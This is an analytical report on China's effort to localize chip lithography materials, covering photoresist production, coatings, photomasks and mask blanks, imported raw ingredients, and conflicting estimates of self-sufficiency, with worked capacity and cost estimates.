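In March 2026, Dinglong started production at a plant in Qianjiang, Hubei province, that can make 300 tonnes of KrF and ArF resist a year. It already had a 30-tonne line there. Tang (2026) reports in *Dinglong Starts Mass Production at China's First Full-Process IC Photoresist Plant* that the new plant carries out every stage from making the basic ingredients to mixing the finished resist, and also produces photoacid generators and quenchers. It can make more than 30 types of resist, but customers were still testing over half of them when it opened.

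By June, the plant had delivered "hundreds of gallons" of KrF and immersion ArF resist to two leading foundries, according to Hubei Dinglong's *Announcement on Voluntary Disclosure of Progress on Significant Orders* (2026). The foundries were using it on their production lines and had ordered nearly 1,000 gallons more. A gallon of resist weighs about 3.8 kg, so the new orders came to

1,000 × 3.8 kg = 3.8 tonnes

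or 1.3% of the plant's annual capacity. The plant could make that much in less than five days.

The order looks more substantial when compared with a fab's consumption. Suppose a fab uses 2 millilitres of resist per coat and processes 50,000 wafers a month. One layer then takes 100 litres a month, so 1,000 gallons (3,785 litres) would supply six layers for about six months. If each wafer needs 80 coats, the fab uses about 8,000 litres a month, or roughly 96 tonnes a year. Dinglong's plant has enough capacity to meet the full resist needs of three such fabs, but it can supply only the layers for which a fab has approved one of its KrF or ArF recipes.

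Nata also appears to use little of its capacity. It said in February 2026 that it could make 50 tonnes of ArF resist a year. Its resist revenue in 2025 was just over 20 million yuan, according to *前驱体与电子特气基本盘稳健，ArF光刻胶产业化进程加快* ("Precursors and electronic gases stay solid as ArF resist commercialization speeds up"; Zhao, 2026). Dinglong's resists typically sell for 7,000 to 45,000 yuan a gallon. If Nata charges similar prices, it sold about 440 to 2,900 gallons, or 2 to 11 tonnes. That is 3–22% of its capacity, probably near the lower end because ArF resist tends to be expensive.

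Building a large plant before the orders arrive can make sense, because a supplier that qualifies its resist on the large line from the start doesn't have to repeat tests after moving production there. Other suppliers are expanding too. Red Avenue can make 1,000 tonnes of chip resist a year across all classes, and TrendForce reports that Hengkun is using money from its share listing to add about 500 tonnes of KrF and ArF capacity.

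The number of products with repeat orders is a better guide to progress than tonnage. Dinglong had batch orders for eight resists in June 2026, up from three at the end of March. Huanqiu adds that more than ten had reached gallon-scale testing by customers. Some of those should win orders within about a year, and others will fail. A batch order also doesn't show how many layers or wafers use the product.

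### The coatings above and below the resist

Some of the light that passes through the resist bounces off the film beneath and interferes with the incoming light. Whether the two add up or cancel depends on the thickness of the resist. For light of wavelength λ in a film with refractive index n, the exposure swings from strongest to weakest when the thickness changes by

λ / (4n)

For ArF light and an index of 1.7, that is 193 / 6.8, or about 28 nm. The wafer's surface can easily vary by that much, which would make the lines differ in width. A bottom antireflective coating, which the fab spins on before the resist, absorbs the light and prevents this.

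The thin resist used for the finest layers also can't withstand a long etch. Fabs therefore often use a stack of three coatings, with a thick layer of spin-on carbon at the bottom, a thin silicon-containing antireflective coating above it and the resist on top. The fab first etches the resist pattern into the silicon-containing layer. It then uses that layer as a mask to etch the carbon, and the carbon as a mask to etch the target film underneath.

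These coatings have to match the resist chemically. If the coating underneath absorbs acid from the resist, the bottom of each line doesn't dissolve properly and leaves a foot that narrows the gap. If the coating releases acid, the acid eats into the base of the line, and the line may fall over. A fab that changes its resist may therefore have to change the coating too, or ask the new supplier to adapt its resist to the existing coating.

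Frost & Sullivan put the Chinese market for supporting materials used alongside photoresists at 6.3 billion yuan in 2025, nearly as much as the 7.0 billion for resists themselves. American and Japanese companies, including DuPont, Nissan Chemical and Shin-Etsu, still dominate the supply of lithography materials to Chinese fabs.

Hengkun is the most visible Chinese challenger. Spin-on carbon and bottom antireflective coatings made up over 90% of sales of its self-made lithography materials, according to its May 2025 reply to the Shanghai exchange. It is therefore mainly a coatings company, although the press usually calls it a photoresist maker. At the time, customers were still testing its silicon-containing coating and its top coat. Red Avenue has begun selling antireflective coatings, and Dinglong is developing antireflective coatings and spin-on carbon.

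A missing coating can stop production even if the resist is Chinese. Suppose a fine immersion layer needs four materials (spin-on carbon, a silicon-containing coating, resist and a top coat), and the fab has approved a Chinese version of each for half of its fine layers. If the approvals were spread at random, only one layer in 16 would have approved Chinese versions of all four. The real overlap is probably greater, because fabs can test the materials together. But if the fab has not approved any Chinese silicon-containing coating, a layer that needs one cannot run on Chinese materials alone.

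The gap is smaller for edge-bead remover, the solvent that washes resist off the rim of the wafer. Red Avenue's sales of it passed 10 million yuan in 2025, but foreign companies still supply most of the G5 grade for advanced 300 mm processes.

### EUV resist without an EUV scanner

Only three companies, JSR, Tokyo Ohka and Shin-Etsu, can mass-produce EUV resist, according to TrendForce. Chinese fabs have no commercial EUV machines, so the lack of a Chinese EUV resist does not limit the chips they make today, but it would matter if China built its own EUV machine.

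The trade-off between dose and roughness is harsher for EUV resist. An EUV photon has about 14 times the energy of an ArF photon, so the same dose contains about one-fourteenth as many photons, and their number varies almost four times as much relative to the average. Ordinary resins also absorb EUV weakly. Some newer resists contain metals such as tin, which absorb it better, and in 2025 a group at Tsinghua University in Beijing reported a resist that uses tellurium for the same reason.

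Chemists can do much of this work without a scanner. They can calculate how strongly a compound absorbs EUV, make it in small amounts and see how it dissolves. They can also write fine patterns with an electron beam. This is a useful substitute because most of the chemical changes in EUV exposure are caused by electrons that the photons knock loose in the resist. But the electrons in a beam writer start with far more energy and spread differently, so these tests give only approximate values for dose and roughness.

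Shanghai has a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that produces intense light, including EUV. Researchers there can overlap two EUV beams to print a pattern of fine stripes in a photoresist, then measure the resist's resolution, sensitivity and roughness. This method prints only simple repeating patterns over small areas, which makes rare defects hard to study.

If researchers print 100 million holes, spaced 40 nm apart in a square field 0.4 mm wide, and find every one open, they can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 in 100 million would be blocked. A chip with a billion such holes could still have 30 blocked. To show that such a chip would average fewer than 0.1 blocked holes, they would have to inspect every hole in about 300 fields and find none blocked.

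Researchers without a scanner can therefore identify promising chemistry but can't produce a resist that is ready for a fab. The supplier has to learn how the resist behaves with real masks, in the scanner's low-pressure hydrogen, and over thousands of wafers. Japanese suppliers can do this with customers that own ASML machines. In December 2025, Reuters reported that a Chinese team in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. If the machine starts exposing wafers regularly, Chinese resist makers could begin these tests. They would then face the same layer-by-layer qualification that they are still going through with ArF resists.

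## Can China make the photomasks and mask blanks that advanced chips need?

SMIC very probably makes the photomasks for its own 7nm-class chips. China's independent mask shops are far behind. At the end of 2025, the leading ones were selling masks for 90nm chips and working to get finer ones approved. The independents buy their high-grade mask blanks (the coated plates that become masks) mainly from Japan, and SMIC probably does too. The most important mask-making machines come from Japan and the United States.

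### From blank to finished mask

A mask blank is a very flat plate of synthetic quartz, which lets ultraviolet light through, coated with a thin light-blocking film and usually a layer of resist. The finished mask carries the pattern of one chip layer, typically at four times its final size because the lithography machine's lenses shrink it.

Longtu Photomask, an independent mask maker in Shenzhen, described the mask-making process in a May 2026 reply to the Shanghai exchange, which had questioned its plan to raise up to 1.46 billion yuan for a new production line. Light rounds off corners and shortens lines as it passes through the mask's small openings, so engineers first distort the shapes in the design data to make the pattern on the wafer come out right. For finer masks, they also correct for electron scattering in the resist and uneven etching.

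A writing machine then draws the pattern in the resist with a laser or, for fine features, an electron beam. The beam has to trace the whole pattern, which takes from tens of minutes to more than ten hours per mask. The shop develops the resist, etches away the uncovered film and cleans the plate.

A flaw in the mask can reappear on every wafer the fab prints with it, so the shop uses inspection machines to compare the whole pattern with the design data and repairs faults with an electron beam. Finally, it glues a thin transparent membrane, called a pellicle, over the pattern so that dust lands on the membrane, where it is out of focus. The glue can bend the plate enough to move the pattern, and Longtu lists this as one of the problems it had to solve for 40nm to 28nm masks.

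### Binary and phase-shift blanks

A binary blank has a chromium film, so every spot on the finished mask is either clear or opaque. Longtu says these blanks work for chips at 130nm and above. On finer masks, the openings are so close together that their light overlaps in the dark strip between them and blurs the pattern.

A phase-shift blank has an extra film of molybdenum silicide between the quartz and the chromium. The film lets about 6% of the light through but reverses its waves, so that crests line up with the troughs of the light from the openings. The reversed light cancels some of the spill and sharpens the edges. To reverse the waves, the film needs a thickness of

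λ / (2 × (n − 1))

where n is its refractive index. For 193 nm light and an index of about 2.35, that is roughly 71 nm. An error of 1 nm changes the phase by about 2.5 degrees, so the blank maker has to control the film very closely across the plate. The mask shop also has more to do, because it writes and etches the plate twice, once for each film.

A third kind of blank uses a thin, opaque molybdenum silicide film. Fabs use it for some critical layers at 28nm and below, where a thick film distorts the light in immersion machines. Longtu classes it as a high-end binary blank, so not all binary blanks are older technology.

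Only a few layers of a chip need the most advanced masks. The output of Longtu's planned line for 40nm to 28nm chips would be 55% ordinary binary masks, 40% phase-shift masks and 5% masks of the third kind.

### More masks, and tighter alignment

Multipatterning, which splits one layer's pattern between several exposures, usually requires a separate mask for each exposure. According to the American Enterprise Institute, a modern 7nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and without EUV a fab has to expose the dozen or so most critical layers two to four times. Taking 80 as the number of layers before any splitting:

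| Exposures per critical layer | Critical masks | Other masks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| 2 | 24 | 68 | 92 |
| 4 | 48 | 68 | 116 |

The total number of masks rises by at most 45%, but the number of critical masks quadruples, and those are the slowest to write and the hardest to inspect. Multipatterning that forms lines from sidewalls can need fewer masks.

The masks for a split layer also have to match each other. Suppose a fab prints lines 20 nm wide with 20 nm gaps, using one mask for the odd lines and another for the even ones. If the second set lands 4 nm to one side, the gaps alternate between 16 and 24 nm. With a single mask, all the lines would shift together and the gaps would stay at 20 nm.

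Suppose the fab lets the masks cause 1 nm of this error, which is 4 nm at the mask's larger scale. If the two masks' errors are independent and equally large, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so each mask can be off by only

4 / √2 ≈ 2.8 nm

on a plate about 152 mm wide. The machine that checks the pattern's position has to be more accurate still. Longtu specifies an error below 0.7 nm for its 40nm to 28nm line.

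### SMIC's masks and the independent shops

Fabs make most of their advanced masks themselves. According to Longtu's 2025 annual report summary, masks for chips below 28nm reveal important process secrets, so companies such as Intel, Samsung, TSMC and SMIC rely mainly on their own mask shops. At 28nm and above, fabs prefer to buy from independent shops when they can, because it costs less.

SMIC was already selling 7nm chips in 2022, according to AEI, and is developing a 5nm process. Longtu says that no independent Chinese shop can make masks for chips below 28nm and that only a very few leading Chinese fabs can. SMIC's own shop is therefore the most likely source of its 7nm masks, but this is an inference, because SMIC has not published an account of how it makes them.

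| Mask maker | Most advanced masks in production | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| SMIC's own shop | 7nm-class, very probably | 5nm-class |
| Luxin, part-owned by Newway Photomask | 90nm | preparing 40nm sets for customer tests |
| Longtu | 90nm | 65nm in customer tests |
| Guanshi | not given | 55nm in customer tests |
| Jingrui, part-owned by the chipmaker Nexchip | none yet | plant for 28nm and above, from 2027 |

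The entries for the independent shops come from Longtu's reply and mostly describe the end of 2025. Longtu is raising money to fill the gap at 40nm to 28nm, so it has a reason to make the gap look large. But it takes its descriptions of Luxin and Guanshi from annual reports by companies that have a reason to make the gap look small.

Longtu describes localization as fairly high for masks at 130nm and above, rising quickly between 130nm and 65nm, and extremely low between 40nm and 28nm. Tekscend and DNP of Japan and Photronics of the United States dominate independent sales to Chinese fabs in the 40nm to 28nm range. Tekscend has a plant in Shanghai, and Photronics and DNP share one in Xiamen, so a fab can buy a foreign company's mask without importing it.

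Independent mask makers have earned little so far from their progress at finer nodes. Longtu earned about 2 million yuan from phase-shift masks in 2025, less than 1% of its revenue. At about 4,400 yuan each, the average price of its quartz masks, that would be fewer than 500 masks. Phase-shift masks cost more, so the actual number was probably lower. The writing machines at Longtu's new Zhuhai plant ran for only a third of their available hours that year.

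The next step will also be slow. An electron-beam writer takes 12 to 18 months to arrive and more than two years to bring into use. Fabs then need 18 to 24 months or longer to qualify a supplier's 40nm to 28nm masks. Longtu's financial projections show construction of the new line starting in 2027, first mask sales in 2029 and full output in 2033.

### Who supplies the blanks

Longtu buys its quartz blanks mainly from Hoya and Shin-Etsu of Japan, and its pellicles from Shin-Etsu and Mitsui. Two Chinese firms, Chuanxin in Shanghai and Shaoguang in Changsha, have supplied it with blanks for less demanding masks. Longtu treats them as possible future replacements for the Japanese suppliers, which suggests it does not yet consider their blanks good enough for its finest masks.

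A Chinese company has entered the market for higher-grade mask blanks through an acquisition. The South Korean company SKC (2020) said that two manufacturers dominated the world market for high-end blanks, and it spent about 43 billion won on a factory in Cheonan to compete with them. Its subsidiary SK Enpulse concentrated on ArF and phase-shift blanks and has supplied SK Hynix since 2023 (Noh, 2024, *SK Hynix to procure blank masks from own affiliate*).

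Fusion New Material, a Chinese maker of conductive pastes for solar cells, agreed to buy the business for 68 billion won ($49 million) (Tang, *China's Fusion New Material Gains on Plan to Buy Chip Raw Material*, 2025). The company completed the purchase in March 2026 for 298 million yuan, less than the agreed price (GMT8 Press, *Aggregate Materials*, 2026). Several Chinese mask shops had already approved the blanks.

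The purchase gives a Chinese owner proven technology for ArF blanks, but the blanks are still made in South Korea, whose government could restrict their export. Fusion could build a similar line in China, though it would have to qualify the new line's blanks and find a supplier of quartz plates.

There seems to be no published figure for how many ArF blanks China makes or imports. Global Info Research's *Global Blank Mask (Photomask Substrates) Market 2026* values world sales of all blanks at $1.775 billion in 2025. Longtu's projections allow a rough estimate of China's spending on mask materials. At full output, materials for the new line, mostly blanks and pellicles, would cost 247.5 million yuan a year, or 16,500 yuan per mask. That is 27.5% of the line's expected revenue. Longtu cites an estimate of 10 billion yuan for China's 2025 market for masks used in wafer fabs. If materials take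 the same share of that market, mask makers spend about 2.75 billion yuan a year on them. This estimate covers every grade, so it doesn't show how much goes to Chinese suppliers of ArF blanks.

### Why masks follow designs

Masks are reusable, so the number a fab needs depends more on how many designs it makes than on how many wafers it processes. AEI calculates that one immersion machine could in theory make 2.4 million passes over wafers a year. A single mask in that machine could therefore print one layer on all the wafers of a large fab. In practice, fabs keep extra copies because masks need cleaning and slowly deteriorate, and several machines may print the same layer at once.

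Compare two hypothetical fabs that each process 600,000 wafers a year, with 50 masks in a set:

| | One design | 300 designs |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers per design | 600,000 | 2,000 |
| Sets per design, with spares | 3 | 1 |
| Masks | 150 | 15,000 |

The two fabs use similar amounts of resist, but the second needs 100 times as many masks. A fab that makes memory or one popular processor is like the first, and a contract chipmaker with many small customers is more like the second.

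Mask prices matter mainly for designs that sell in small numbers. Longtu cites Tekscend's share prospectus, which gives a price of $80,000 to $500,000 for a set of masks for 90nm to 40nm chips. At the top price, the masks add $250 to the cost of each wafer if the design is made on 2,000 wafers, but less than $1 if it is made on 600,000. The broker Huayuan Securities (华源证券, 2025) gives a much higher price of $1.5–2.1 million for a set at 65nm to 45nm, but its figures come from a lithography textbook, so they probably date from when those nodes were newer.

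The number of masks a fab buys is a poor guide to its output. An undeclared fab that made only one AI chip design would need a few hundred masks, no matter how many wafers it processed.

### Blanks, writers or inspection tools?

For new mask shops, electron-beam writers are probably the tightest limit. Longtu's reply lists the foreign suppliers of its main tools and the Chinese companies that might replace them:

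| Tool | Foreign suppliers | Possible Chinese suppliers | Planned spending on the new line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | NuFlare and JEOL (Japan) | a state research institute, CETC's 48th | 340 million yuan for 4 |
| Defect inspection | KLA (US) | Yuwei, Weipu | 528 million yuan for 6 |
| Developing, etching and other processing | SUSS MicroTec (Germany), Applied Materials (US) | Ruize, Leuven Instruments | 372.5 million yuan for 8 |

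The spending on mask writers includes one cheaper laser machine. Yuwei and Weipu have already delivered some tools to Longtu's existing plant, but Longtu mentions no delivery from the 48th institute.

Inspection is a close second to mask writing as a constraint. It costs the most, and the main supplier is American, so the US government can restrict it directly. But a mask shop without the best inspection tools can use an expensive workaround, which is to have a fab print test wafers with the mask and look for flaws that repeat in the same place. Mask writers have no comparable substitute on the finest layers. Longtu expects to be able to import both kinds of tool because current export rules mainly target more advanced processes, but that would change if governments extended the rules to 28nm.

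SMIC is in a different position because it already has the tools for 7nm-class masks. If each of the 48 critical masks in the earlier example takes 12 hours to write, one design needs

48 × 12 = 576 hours

or 24 days on one machine. A writer that runs 85% of the time could complete the critical masks for about 13 designs a year. China has few AI chip designs, so a handful of writers could serve all of them for as long as SMIC could keep the machines in repair.

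SMIC has to keep buying mask blanks, but it could stockpile them. Twenty designs with 116 masks each would take 2,320 blanks. At about a third of a kilogram per plate, these would weigh less than a tonne, and at Longtu's projected cost the total would be about 38 million yuan. The resist on a blank deteriorates in storage, but SMIC could buy the plates uncoated and apply the resist later. A ban on blanks would therefore hurt independent mask shops with thousands of customer designs more than it would hurt a fab that makes a few AI chips and has stockpiled blanks.

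## Which raw materials are still imported beneath products labelled Chinese?

A material counts as Chinese if a company in China mixed, cast or polished the final product, even if the ingredients came from abroad. The most serious gaps are in photoresist ingredients, fine abrasives, chip-grade silicon and very pure quartz. For most of these, China has the basic raw material but few companies that can purify it consistently and have customer approval. Helium is the clearest case where China lacks the resource.

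### An ArF resist traced backwards

To mix ArF resist, a Chinese company dissolves a resin, a photoacid generator and a little quencher in a solvent, then filters the liquid. The resin is a polymer, a long chain of small molecules called monomers. ArF resins typically combine about three monomers. One carries the side group that the photoacid cuts off, another helps the film stick to the wafer, and the third helps it withstand etching. Many of these resins contain adamantane, a cage of ten carbon atoms that resists etching without absorbing much 193 nm light.

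The monomer maker attaches these groups to methacrylic acid and removes the impurities. Chinese companies make both methacrylic acid and adamantane from petrochemicals.

| Layer | Main foreign makers | Chinese makers |
|---|---|---|
| Finished resist | JSR, Tokyo Ohka, Shin-Etsu, Fujifilm | Nata, Dinglong, Red Avenue, Xuzhou B&C |
| Resin | Maruzen Petrochemical, Shin-Etsu, DuPont, Mitsubishi Chemical | Dinglong, Xuzhou B&C |
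| Monomers | Osaka Organic, Mitsubishi Chemical | Dinglong, Xuzhou B&C, possibly Wanrun |
| Photoacid generator | Toyo Gosei | Dinglong, Xuzhou B&C |
| Solvent | Toyo Gosei, Dow | several |
| Basic petrochemicals | many | many |

GII Research, a seller of market reports, lists ten leading makers of the resins used in ArF and KrF photoresist, none of them Chinese. It estimates that the top seven had about 80% of sales in 2024. One of the ten is Shin-Etsu, which also makes photoresist, so a Chinese resist maker may have to buy resin from a competitor. The Chinese market for these resins is small because Chinese companies make so little ArF and KrF resist. GII estimates it at $7.3 million in 2024, a fifth of the North American figure, and expects it to grow elevenfold by 2031.

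The Japanese suppliers are closely tied to each other. Toyo Gosei makes photoacid generators and high-purity solvents, and its largest customer, Shin-Etsu, accounted for 16.4% of sales in the year to March 2026, according to Envalith's company profile *Toyo Gosei Co.,Ltd*. Osaka Organic's largest customer is JSR, with 14.5% of sales, according to Envalith's *OSAKA ORGANIC CHEMICAL INDUSTRY LTD*. Tokyo Ohka owns about 2% of Osaka Organic. Having customers like these gives a supplier good reasons not to help a Chinese newcomer.

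The hard ingredients weigh very little. Suppose a thin ArF resist is 96% solvent, 3.5% resin, 0.4% photoacid generator and 0.1% quencher and other additives, which is a plausible recipe. A thousand gallons, or 3.8 tonnes, then contains:

- 3,650 kg of solvent
- 133 kg of resin
- 15 kg of photoacid generator
- 4 kg of quencher and other additives

If a Chinese resist maker buys only the solvent in China, the resist is 96% Chinese by weight, but making it still requires small amounts of imported chemicals. Ingredients that keep well are cheap to stockpile in such small quantities. Dry resin and photoacid generator generally keep longer than mixed resist, so the resist maker could hold a larger reserve of them than a fab could hold of the mixed resist.

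### Does Osaka Organic make 70% of the world's ArF monomers?

The claim that Osaka Organic "already has a 70% share of the market" for ArF monomers dates back at least to a Reuters story of July 2023, carried by The Japan Times (2023). The story's opening doesn't specify who measured the share, for which year, or whether by value or volume. In July 2026 CFi repeated the number as a share of world supply, next to a broker's case for buying stock in Chinese competitors. This adds no evidence, because the figure was three years old by then and CFi gives no source for it.

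The company itself claims less. Osaka Organic Chemical Industry's *統合報告書 2023* (2023) ("Integrated report 2023") lists ArF monomers among the products in which it ranks first. Its half-year report of July 2026 calls ArF resist ingredients the main product of its semiconductor business. Neither report gives a market share percentage.

Its sales allow a rough check. Osaka Organic's electronic materials business, which also serves display makers, sold 9.69 billion yen of products in the six months to May 2026. That is about $126 million a year at 154 yen to the dollar. Even if all of it were ArF monomers, a 70% share would imply a world market of no more than

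$126 million / 0.7 = $180 million

or about 5% of the $3.3 billion that fabs spent on photoresists of all kinds in 2025. This is plausible for an ingredient, so the claim passes the test, but a share of 50% would pass it too.

MarketPublishers' *Global ArF Photoresist Monomer Market Research Report 2026* (2026) lists Mitsubishi Chemical, Idemitsu, Nippon Soda, South Korea's ENF and two Chinese companies, Jiuri and HMT, as competitors. It leaves out Osaka Organic, so the list is a poor guide to which suppliers matter.

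Osaka Organic is very probably the largest seller of resist monomers, and it may well have had about 70% of open-market sales in 2023. Its share of all production is probably lower, because some resist and resin makers produce monomers for their own use.

The figure also gives little indication of how much Chinese companies buy from Osaka Organic. About 85% of the company's electronic materials sales were in Japan. Sales to the rest of Asia and Australia, including South Korea and Taiwan, were 1.47 billion yen in six months. Unless Japanese trading companies resell large amounts to China, most of the Osaka Organic monomers that reach Chinese fabs arrive in Japanese resist.

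A Japanese ban on monomer exports would therefore barely affect the resist that Chinese fabs use now, since they import most of it ready-mixed, but it would hurt the Chinese companies trying to replace that resist. Osaka Organic would lose little revenue, since it earned only about 7% of its total from selling electronic materials to that whole region. Of the possible restrictions on resist, this one would delay localization the most for the least cost to Japan, provided that Chinese companies still can't make good monomers themselves.

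### What "full-process" covers

According to Tang, Dinglong uses "full-process" to mean that its Qianjiang plant starts from monomers. The plant also makes its own resin and photoacid generators, so it covers every difficult layer in the table above.

Dinglong says it has achieved "in-house preparation or domestic supply" of the key ingredients, so it may buy some of them from other Chinese companies, which may import their own ingredients. It doesn't say how many of its 40 or so resists contain only Chinese ingredients. Its "full-process" claim also doesn't cover the basic petrochemicals, which are easy to buy, or the fine filters, ultraclean bottles and test equipment, some of which probably come from abroad.

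The main difficulty in making the resin is keeping chain length, the ratio of monomers and traces of metal nearly constant from one batch to the next. Scale is less of an obstacle. If the plant's entire capacity of 300 tonnes went to the thin ArF resist described above, it would need only about 10 tonnes of resin a year, which a few modest reactors could make. Dinglong was already reporting its own resins, monomers and photoacid generators in December 2024, when its first resist orders came to little more than 1 million yuan, according to TrendForce. Repeat orders since then are better evidence that the ingredients are consistent, at least in the products that fabs are buying.

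Other Chinese companies are moving upstream too. Huxiu reports that Red Avenue's subsidiary Kempur is extending from KrF resist into resin. Xuzhou B&C makes monomers, resins and photoacid generators as well as finished resist. CFi says Wanrun, which makes display chemicals, could benefit from replacing Japanese monomers, but this is a broker's expectation, not a record of sales. Osaka Organic plans to spend 10 billion yen (about $65 million) on a new semiconductor materials plant in Yamagata, according to BIS Research's *Osaka Organic Chemical to Invest ¥10 Billion in New Semiconductor Materials Facility* (2025). Its sales of ingredients for EUV resist are growing fast, so the market leader is moving into EUV as Chinese companies catch up in ArF.

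Older resists are much less of a problem, because the resin in g-line and i-line resist is usually a purified relative of the phenol-formaldehyde resins that Red Avenue already sells to tyre makers.

### Abrasives and pad polymers

A slurry maker needs particles of nearly uniform size with almost no metal in them. For the purest silica, producers grow the particles from a distilled silicon compound instead of grinding sand. Japan's Fuso Chemical is a leading supplier. China has enough silicon for this but has lacked control over the particles and a record of supplying fabs. Dinglong now makes two grades of silica as well as alumina and ceria, and Anji has begun to use its own ceria.

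China refines most of the world's cerium, but its fabs probably still buy some ceria slurry from Japan, because ceria, a cheap metal oxide, is a good abrasive only when its particles have the right size and shape.

China is a huge producer of the polyurethane chemicals that go into pads, but pad makers have traditionally bought special grades from a few foreign companies. Dinglong's purchases partly bear out its claim to make all its core pad ingredients, including the hollow spheres:

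| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pads and cushion layers made | 150,000 | 650,000 |
| Pad materials bought from a Taiwanese pad maker | 28.7 million yuan | 40.1 million yuan |
| The same, per piece made | 191 yuan | 62 yuan |
| Bought from a Hong Kong trader in microspheres | 13.7 million yuan | not among the top five suppliers |

If purchases from the Hong Kong trader had grown in line with output, they would have reached about 59 million yuan in 2025, making the trader Dinglong's largest supplier. Dinglong has therefore probably replaced most of those spheres, although it could have switched to another importer. The Taiwanese company was still Dinglong's second-largest supplier, so the pads were not made entirely from mainland materials.

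### Silicon and quartz

Wafer makers melt polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon in lumps or rods. China produces well over a million tonnes a year, nearly all of it for solar cells. Chips need far less. If each 300 mm wafer takes 250 grams of polysilicon, counting what the maker saws and grinds away, a market of 3 million wafers a month needs

3,000,000 × 12 × 0.25 kg = 9,000 tonnes a year

which is less than 1% of Chinese output. But chip-grade polysilicon has to be much purer than most solar material, and the main suppliers are Wacker of Germany, Hemlock of the United States and Tokuyama of Japan. Chinese producers, including a subsidiary of the solar company GCL, also sell chip-grade material. But wafer makers are as slow to switch suppliers as fabs are.

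The crucible that holds the molten silicon is harder to localize. It slowly dissolves into the melt, so its inner surface has to be extremely pure quartz. Much of the world's best natural quartz comes from two mining operations around Spruce Pine, North Carolina, which Hurricane Helene shut down for some weeks in 2024. China has plenty of ordinary quartz but has not yet shown that it is mining a comparable deposit. In April 2025 its natural resources ministry announced discoveries of high-purity quartz in Henan and Xinjiang. Crucible makers can also line the inside with synthetic quartz, which costs more but does not require high-purity ore.

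Mask blanks always use synthetic quartz. Producers make it by burning a purified silicon compound, usually silicon tetrachloride, and collecting the glass. Silicon tetrachloride is cheap because Chinese polysilicon plants produce large amounts of it as a by-product. However, the plate for an ArF mask must be free of bubbles, barely alter polarized light and survive years of laser pulses. Shin-Etsu and AGC of Japan are among the few companies that make such plates. Japanese companies hold over 90% of the market for photoresists and mask blanks at the finest nodes, according to Digital Today, a South Korean news site. A Chinese company that coats its own blanks may therefore still buy the glass from Japan.

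### Helium and metals

Fabs use helium to cool wafers during etching and to find leaks. Companies extract it from natural gas, but most Chinese gas contains too little to extract cheaply. Chinese plants recover some from the gas left over after liquefying natural gas, but China imports most of its supply, in recent years mainly from Qatar and Russia. China can recycle helium, store some and choose friendlier sellers, but it can't become self-sufficient through better chemistry alone.

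Most other feedstocks for gases are easier to source within China. Neon, krypton and xenon come from the air, and China's large steel industry already runs the plants that separate them. The fluorine in etching gases comes from fluorspar, which China mines in large quantities.

Sputtering targets are made from metals such as copper, aluminium and titanium. China refines large amounts of all three, but only a few companies purify them enough for chips, and Japanese and American companies have long supplied the purest grades. China also refines tantalum, including at a large plant in Ningxia, but imports much of the ore from central Africa and Brazil. A war in Congo might disrupt that ore supply, but a Japanese or American export ban would have little effect on it.

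### Four kinds of gap

How long replacement takes depends on what is missing:

| What China lacks | Examples | Likely time to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Only a qualified supplier | pad polymers, some chip-grade polysilicon | 1 to 3 years |
| Purification or process control | ArF monomers and resins, fine abrasives, quartz for ArF blanks | 3 to 7 years or more |
| Rights to a patent | some newer photoacid generators | until it expires, or sooner with a new design |
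| The ore or gas | helium, tantalum, possibly natural high-purity quartz | no date; needs imports, recycling or a substitute |

The first two ranges are rough estimates based on how long Chinese suppliers took to develop and qualify finished products. Both are measured from the start of serious work, and some projects are already years old.

Patents are probably the weakest of these barriers. A patent applies only in the countries that granted it, so a Chinese company selling to Chinese fabs is constrained only by Chinese patents. The basic inventions behind ArF resins date from the 1990s, and their patents have expired. Newer compounds are still patented, which matters more to a company that wants to export. A government facing an embargo could also let its companies ignore foreign owners' patent rights.

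China's dependence on imported ore lasts longest, but it gives the United States and Japan little leverage unless they control the ore. They have the most leverage over the chemicals in the second row, which a few companies supply in small quantities and which take a long time to copy.

### What the rest of the world buys from China

China mines more than half of the world's fluorspar and most of its tungsten, produces nearly all of its raw gallium and refines most of its rare earths. Japanese producers of hydrofluoric acid have long bought fluorspar or crude acid from China, purified it and sold some of the result back to Chinese fabs.

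Some of these materials matter more to AI chips than others. Gallium goes mainly into radio, power and optical chips, so a cut-off would affect processors only indirectly. Every advanced fab uses fluorine and tungsten in its processes, and yttrium, a rare earth, protects the inside walls of its etching machines.

China has already used some of its leverage over raw materials. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in August 2023, and added tungsten and several rare earths, including yttrium, in 2025. By January 2026 China and Japan were in a series of disputes over dumping and rare-earth exports. DIGITIMES's *News tagged ARF* (2026) links these disputes to China's effort to localize photoresist faster.

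Other countries could replace much of what China sells, because fluorspar and rare earths exist elsewhere and refiners can recover gallium when they process aluminium ore. But they would need several years to build mines and refineries, and would have to keep them running when Chinese prices fall. A Chinese company trying to make monomers for ArF photoresist would also need years, but much less money. The two sides could therefore hurt each other for a similar length of time, and a government that cut off resist ingredients would have to expect China to restrict metal exports in return.

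## Why do self-sufficiency estimates conflict, and what do forecasts of full independence assume?

Chinese companies probably supplied 5–10% by value of the photoresist that chip factories in China bought in 2025. Published estimates range from "low single digits" to about 15%, mostly because they measure different things, often without specifying which. Forecasts of independence have a similar ambiguity, and some could come true even if advanced chip factories still bought nearly all their ArF resist from Japan.

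### The figures side by side

Most of the photoresist figures come from a few sources that others repeat. *光刻材料全链条国产提速* ("Localization speeds up across lithography materials"), published by the Chinese broker Founder Securities in July 2026, cites rates from the China Electronics Materials Association. Hengkun's May 2025 reply to the Shanghai exchange cites Frost & Sullivan. *Advanced Materials Intelligence* (2026), by WireScreen, an American seller of data on Chinese companies, gives lower figures without a source.

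| Product | Rate | Period | Source | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chip resists | about 15% | 2024 | Huxiu, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
| All resists | about 10% | 2024 | TrendForce, December 2025 | not defined |
| All resists | low single digits | not given | WireScreen, April 2026 | not defined |
| All resists | 40% | reported aim for 2026 | TrendForce, December 2025 | not defined |
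| g-line and i-line | over 30% | mid-2026 | Huxiu, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
| g-line and i-line | 20–25% | mid-2026 | Founder, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
| i-line | about 10% | not given | Hengkun, May 2025 | 300 mm wafers only |
| KrF | over 15% | 2025 | Huxiu, July 2026 | value or volume not given |
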